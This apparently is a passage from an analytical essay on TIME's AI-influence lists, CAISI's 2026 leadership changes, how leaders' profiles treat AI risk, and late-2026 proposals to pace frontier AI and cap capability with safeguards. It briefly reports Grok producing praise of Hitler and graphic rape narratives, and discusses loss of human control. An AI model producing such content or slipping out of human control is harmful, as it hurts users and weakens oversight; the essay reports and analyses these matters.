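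Three people led CAISI in 2026. Collin Burns lost the job after the White House realised that he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*. The administration was then in a legal fight with Anthropic over military uses of its models. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported the resignation on 21 July. Raman was also new to NIST. The Senate had confirmed him in May and he was sworn in on 30 June, according to ANSI's *Movers and Shakers* (2026).

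Just over a month after Fall's departure, TIME put Raman in the Leaders section. TIME usually places officials in other sections. The Leaders section had no officials in 2023 or 2025, though the Daily Tribune noted Congresswoman Anna Eshoo among the other honorees in 2023. The 2024 section included Zhuang Rongwen, the Chinese internet regulator. That year's list also honoured Elizabeth Kelly, an earlier head of Raman's centre, according to NIST's *TIME Recognizes Elizabeth Kelly as one of the 100 most influential people* (2024).

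TIME seems to sort officials between Leaders and Shapers as loosely as it sorts executives. It may treat officials who run an organisation as Leaders and those who advise or make rules as Shapers, but in 2026 it listed Doreen Bogdan-Martin, who runs the United Nations' telecommunication agency, as a Shaper.

Whether an official appears in the Leaders section is a poor guide to their power. Raman, who is in the section in 2026, runs some of the tests, but the national security agencies handle part of the testing themselves. TIME's *Arvind Raman* (2026) quotes him as saying, "We are not regulatory by any means," and he described his centre's purpose as helping the industry. Sacks was on the 2026 list too, again outside the Leaders section, although he had helped to delay the order that much of the testing is based on and may have shortened the tests.

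In 2025 the government was already deciding whether Nvidia could sell certain chips to China, and it demanded a share of the revenue in return. The change from no officials on the list in 2025 to one in 2026 therefore does not show that government had become more powerful. The June order is better evidence of a change, since it gave the government a formal way to examine frontier models before release, though only if the developers agree.

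Even CAISI's work may depend on people above Raman. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) said that staff at a Commerce Department centre for AI safety were informally reporting to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. The report calls the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which appears to be CAISI under a new name.

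## What the profiles say about the risks of AI

The 2025 profiles contain little about what the Leaders themselves fear from AI. Only two of the nine profiles classified below include a risk view, meaning a statement about harm from AI that the reporter attributes to the person profiled. Dario Amodei warned of lost jobs and Matthew Prince of damage to publishers. Neither warning is about people losing control of AI, a danger Amodei had discussed with TIME a year earlier.

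### Risks in nine of the profiles

The table lists harms that the profiles mention, whether actual, possible or alleged in a lawsuit. It also shows who made each claim, because a reporter's criticism of a company doesn't show what its chief executive thinks. The risk categories are loss of human control, misuse, lost jobs, concentrated power, rivalry between states, and harm to publishers or users. Pollution fits none of these, so it has its own label.

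Most of the rows are based on the print issue of TIME. Musk's is based on the website, Prince's on his in-depth profile, and Altman's on what appears to be a retelling in Alfapress' *Young Visionaries/ “The Times” announces the most influential figures in AI* (2025).

| Profile | Harm mentioned | Kind | Who made the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matthew Prince | AI answers keep readers away from news sites | Harm to publishers | Prince |
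| Dario Amodei | AI eliminates jobs | Lost jobs | Amodei, paraphrased |
| Sam Altman | Security risks of data centres in the United Arab Emirates | Rivalry between states | US national security experts |
| Elon Musk | Grok's praise of Hitler and graphic rape narratives; fumes from gas turbines | Harm to users; pollution | The reporter |
| Steve Huffman | AI companies take Reddit's data without paying | Harm to publishers | Reddit |
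| David Holz | Midjourney infringes copyright | Harm to publishers | Disney and Universal |
| Liang Wenfeng, Adam Evans, Wang Xingxing | None | – | – |
| Jensen Huang, Mark Zuckerberg, Alexandr Wang and Nat Friedman, Fidji Simo, Andy Jassy, Allie K. Miller, Strive Masiyiwa, Cristiano Amon, Ravi Kumar S, C.C. Wei, Ren Zhengfei, Masayoshi Son, Rene Haas, Amnon Shashua | Not assessed | – | – |

A profile marked "not assessed" may discuss risk at length. The nine assessed profiles are not a random sample, so they can't support an estimate for all 23.

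The table does not include loss of human control, misuse or concentrated power. Most of the harms it lists were already in the news as lawsuits or scandals. One would expect this from reporters who had one paragraph per person.

### Amodei on jobs

TIME's print profile of Amodei is about 100 words long, and its warning is one sentence: "Amodei has also warned about AI eliminating jobs." It gives no figures or reasoning. Three months earlier, he had told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) in an interview that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. American unemployment was then a little over 4%, so even the low end of his range was more than double the current rate. He also accused AI companies and the government of "sugar-coating" what was coming.

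The reporter, Billy Perrigo, did note that Anthropic argues for regulation and safety "even as it races to train and deploy ever larger AI systems". He added that Amodei's public positions hadn't hurt the business, whose annualised revenue had quadrupled in six months. That revenue was $4 billion, according to the profile of Anthropic's product chief in the same issue. TIME discloses in a note on Amodei's entry that Salesforce, which is run by TIME's owner, is an investor in Anthropic.

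TIME's 2024 profile of Amodei set out his answer to the charge of racing. He believes that nobody can learn to make powerful AI safe without building and experimenting on the most powerful models, so a safety-minded company has to stay near the front. TIME concluded that this may be true but is "also good for business". Both points seem right. A further weakness is that the argument justifies staying near the front but includes no rule for when to stop.

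By May 2026 Amodei had softened his position on jobs. At an Anthropic press briefing on financial services, alongside JPMorgan Chase's Jamie Dimon, he cited the Jevons paradox, according to Fortune (2026). The paradox, first observed with coal, is that using a resource more efficiently can increase total demand for it. In Amodei's example, automating 90% of a job makes the work much cheaper, so customers may want more of it, and people stay busy with the remaining 10%.

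If people do only a tenth of each piece of work, demand for that work must grow tenfold to keep human hours the same. Demand for some kinds of work, perhaps software, might grow that much, but demand for audits or mortgage paperwork seems unlikely to. Even where the paradox holds, it would not preserve human work on tasks that AI takes over completely. The two positions are compatible, since total employment could hold up while entry-level jobs disappear, but the hopeful one was convenient to stress at an event about selling AI to banks.

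### Prince on publishers

Prince warned that AI could weaken the incentive to create original work. Search used to send authors readers who brought them money and a following, but AI answers do not. Cloudflare argued that if this removes the incentive, "society ends up losing". Prince proposed giving publishers control over crawlers, then using that control to build a new economic model that would also work for AI companies. These companies have a stake too, because their models need new writing to learn from.

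Prince may be right about this risk, but he has an interest in it because his company supplies the control he says publishers deserve. TIME, which gave him the section's only in-depth profile, also has an interest as a publisher. The library abstract for *The 100 Most Influential People in Artificial Intelligence* (Perrigo, Booth and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole 17-page print feature as an article about AI's effect on the internet and content creation. Among the Leaders, TIME therefore gave the most prominence to the risk closest to its own business.

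Huffman's and Holz's profiles cover opposite sides of the dispute over training data. Reddit wants payment for it, and Midjourney defends training without permission. Neither profile includes a comment from the executive himself on whether AI does harm.

### Altman and Musk

Alfapress presents Altman mainly as a politician. Two days into Trump's second term, he stood beside the president to announce Stargate, and in May he travelled to Saudi Arabia with the presidential delegation and met the crown prince. The Information reported that OpenAI later discussed raising money from the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. The only risk Alfapress mentions concerns OpenAI's plan for large data centres in the United Arab Emirates, which surprised some US national security experts, who warned about it. It doesn't include Altman's view of that warning.

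Altman did discuss risk elsewhere, in a long interview with the podcaster Theo Von a month before the list came out. They talked about fears over work, human purpose and the unsolved problem of aligning AI with human values. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman agreed with almost all of Von's doubts but also offered a hopeful vision. Because it is easy to agree with a worried host, the interview is only modest evidence of what Altman believed.

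Musk's profile is more critical. *Elon Musk* (Booth, 2025) devotes about a fifth of its roughly 400 words to concerns about xAI. The concerns are pollution from the temporary gas turbines that power its Colossus data centres in Memphis, and Musk's effort to make Grok "maximally truth-seeking". Shortly before xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, a minor update led an earlier version to call Hitler a "decisive leader" and write graphic rape narratives. The company apologised, suspended Grok on X for a time and withdrew the update. Soon after the launch, xAI announced a contract worth nearly $200 million with the US Department of Defense.

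In the profile, Musk discusses Grok's capabilities and limitations but not its risks. He said that Grok 4 was better than PhD level in every academic subject, that it might sometimes lack common sense, and that it had not yet discovered new physics but that doing so was "just a matter of time". xAI did not respond to TIME's request for comment on the concerns.

### Why silence in a profile is weak evidence

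The profiles of Liang, Evans and Wang Xingxing mention no harm from AI. They are about 50 to 90 words long in print, and the reporters used most of that space to explain why each person was on the list. Liang's profile is about what DeepSeek's R1 really cost. Evans's reports that Salesforce expects AI agents to automate tasks worth more than $6 trillion by 2030. It presents that forecast as a business opportunity, though Amodei might have presented it as a warning about jobs.

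The magazine also put warnings outside the Leaders section. Besides Chappaz, the editor's letter named Pope Leo XIV and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio as people on the list who were raising the alarm, and none of the three is a Leader. Immediately after the list, the same issue ran a feature by Perrigo on the race between American and Chinese firms to build artificial general intelligence, which TIME said could expose the world to "a new kind of threat". An editor who had planned that feature would have had less need to raise the subject in a paragraph about a chief executive.

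### The 2023 statement and the years since

In May 2023, hundreds of AI scientists and chief executives signed a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included Altman (Jacobs, 2023) and Amodei. Musk did not sign it, but two months earlier he had signed an open letter asking labs to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. So a missing signature, like a profile that doesn't mention risk, is not reliable evidence that a leader is unconcerned about it.

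In 2023 Altman told TIME that he was "very optimistic, and prepared for things to go super wrong at any point". Felsenthal and Perrigo (2023), in *100 Most Influential Companies 2023*, wrote that he had become known for emphasizing the risks of AI but was most animated when describing its possibilities.

A year later the question had become whether OpenAI took safety seriously. TIME's *Sam Altman* (2024) reported that several senior safety researchers had resigned from the company, one of whom claimed that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". It also covered Altman's investments in companies that did business with OpenAI and the agreements that restricted what departing staff could say. OpenAI responded to the resignations by setting up a new safety committee, and its board chair said Altman had disclosed his investments. Altman's own warning in the profile was about rivalry between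 states. He had argued in the Washington Post that democracies needed better cybersecurity and more AI hardware to succeed against authoritarian governments, but should also work with China on global norms.

Alfapress's account of the 2025 profile of Altman does not mention the safety dispute. TIME had turned its attention to his political skill, a change that may reflect that year's news more than Altman himself. That December, the magazine described a similar shift across the industry. Campbell (2025) wrote in *The Architects of AI* that Altman and Musk had once warned of catastrophe, but that in 2025 the debate about responsible use "gave way to a sprint to deploy it as fast as possible" (quoted in *TIME names ‘Architects of AI’ its Person of the Year*).

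The 2025 profile of Amodei covers fewer risks than the warnings published before and after it. In 2024 TIME reported his fears that people might lose control of AI smarter than themselves and that, even before that, terrorists or other non-state groups could use AI to make biological, chemical or cyber weapons. The 2025 profile mentions only the risk to jobs. In January 2026 he published an essay on how AI will test humanity. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (Kahn, 2026) recommended it more for its remedies than its warnings. It seems much more likely that the 2025 profile left out the other risks because it was short than that Amodei stopped worrying about control for a year.

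### The proposals of November 2026

Both men later made proposals that deal directly with control. In September 2026, Amodei called for a slowdown, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the call, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) then outlined legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing at frontier labs, place evaluators inside them and let the government block risky training. He opposes a general pause.

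The most unusual part is a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a lab may use a much stronger model to help build the next one. AI now does a growing share of the labs' research, so a flaw in one model could carry over into its successor, and each generation could arrive faster than the last. The wait would give people time to find problems first. But if Chinese developers kept working, they could narrow the gap, since 60 to 90 days is two-thirds or more of the three-month lead that Sebastian Raschka calculated for the best public models.

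On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed instead that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A lab could pass each limit only after showing that its safeguards were adequate, and the limits would change over time. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. That is a stronger commitment than anything in Altman's profiles, but how much it constrains labs depends on who judges the safeguards. A deal among companies would last only as long as each of them kept to it, whereas Amodei would give the government power to stop a lab.

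Limits also need a measure, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. If the model gives the correct words of a text the probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ, its perplexity is (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n). A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and one that gives each a probability of one in five has a perplexity of 5. Perplexity is appealing because anyone with access to the model can calculate it on a fixed text.

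Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's own figures on 4 December and offered to collaborate, but raised serious objections. In Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit based on it would also push labs towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks. This can make a model far more capable without improving its predictions of ordinary text, which perplexity measures, so a lab could stay under the limit while its models became more dangerous. That seems a decisive objection to using perplexity alone, though not to the idea of limits.

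### Whether the warnings serve the companies

David Sacks, who wants light regulation, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", which means that an industry shapes the rules in its own favour. Audits and risk assessments take up a smaller share of a large company's revenue than of a start-up's, so strict rules can protect the firms that ask for them. Warnings can also be good publicity, because a chief executive who says that AI could do half of entry-level office work is also describing what his product may soon be able to do.

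The quarrel between Amodei and Jensen Huang shows how hard it is to separate principle from interest. Huang publicly rebuked Amodei for calling for controls on chip exports to China (Big Technology, 2025). *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports that by August 2025 Amodei was accusing Huang of an "outrageous lie". Nvidia earns money from sales to China, and Anthropic would face weaker competitors if Chinese labs had fewer chips. Since each man took the side that suited his company, their interests don't help to decide who was right.

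The best answer to Sacks is that parts of the plan would hurt Anthropic. A company that wanted only to burden its rivals would not propose giving the government power to stop the company's own training runs, or invite outside evaluators into its laboratory. The waiting period would first bind the labs with the strongest models, including Anthropic. Amodei has also taken positions that put him at a disadvantage. He opposed the ban on state AI laws when Meta and OpenAI were lobbying for one, and his company went to court against the administration over military uses of its models.

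This makes pure self-interest an unlikely explanation for Amodei's position, though it doesn't rule out mixed motives. The case against this explanation is weaker for Altman, whose proposal so far relies on an agreement that the labs would write themselves. In either case, the details of a law would be better evidence than its supporters' motives, especially whether it exempts small developers and whether its thresholds apply to the sponsors' own models. Self-interest may also influence Sacks, given his investments.
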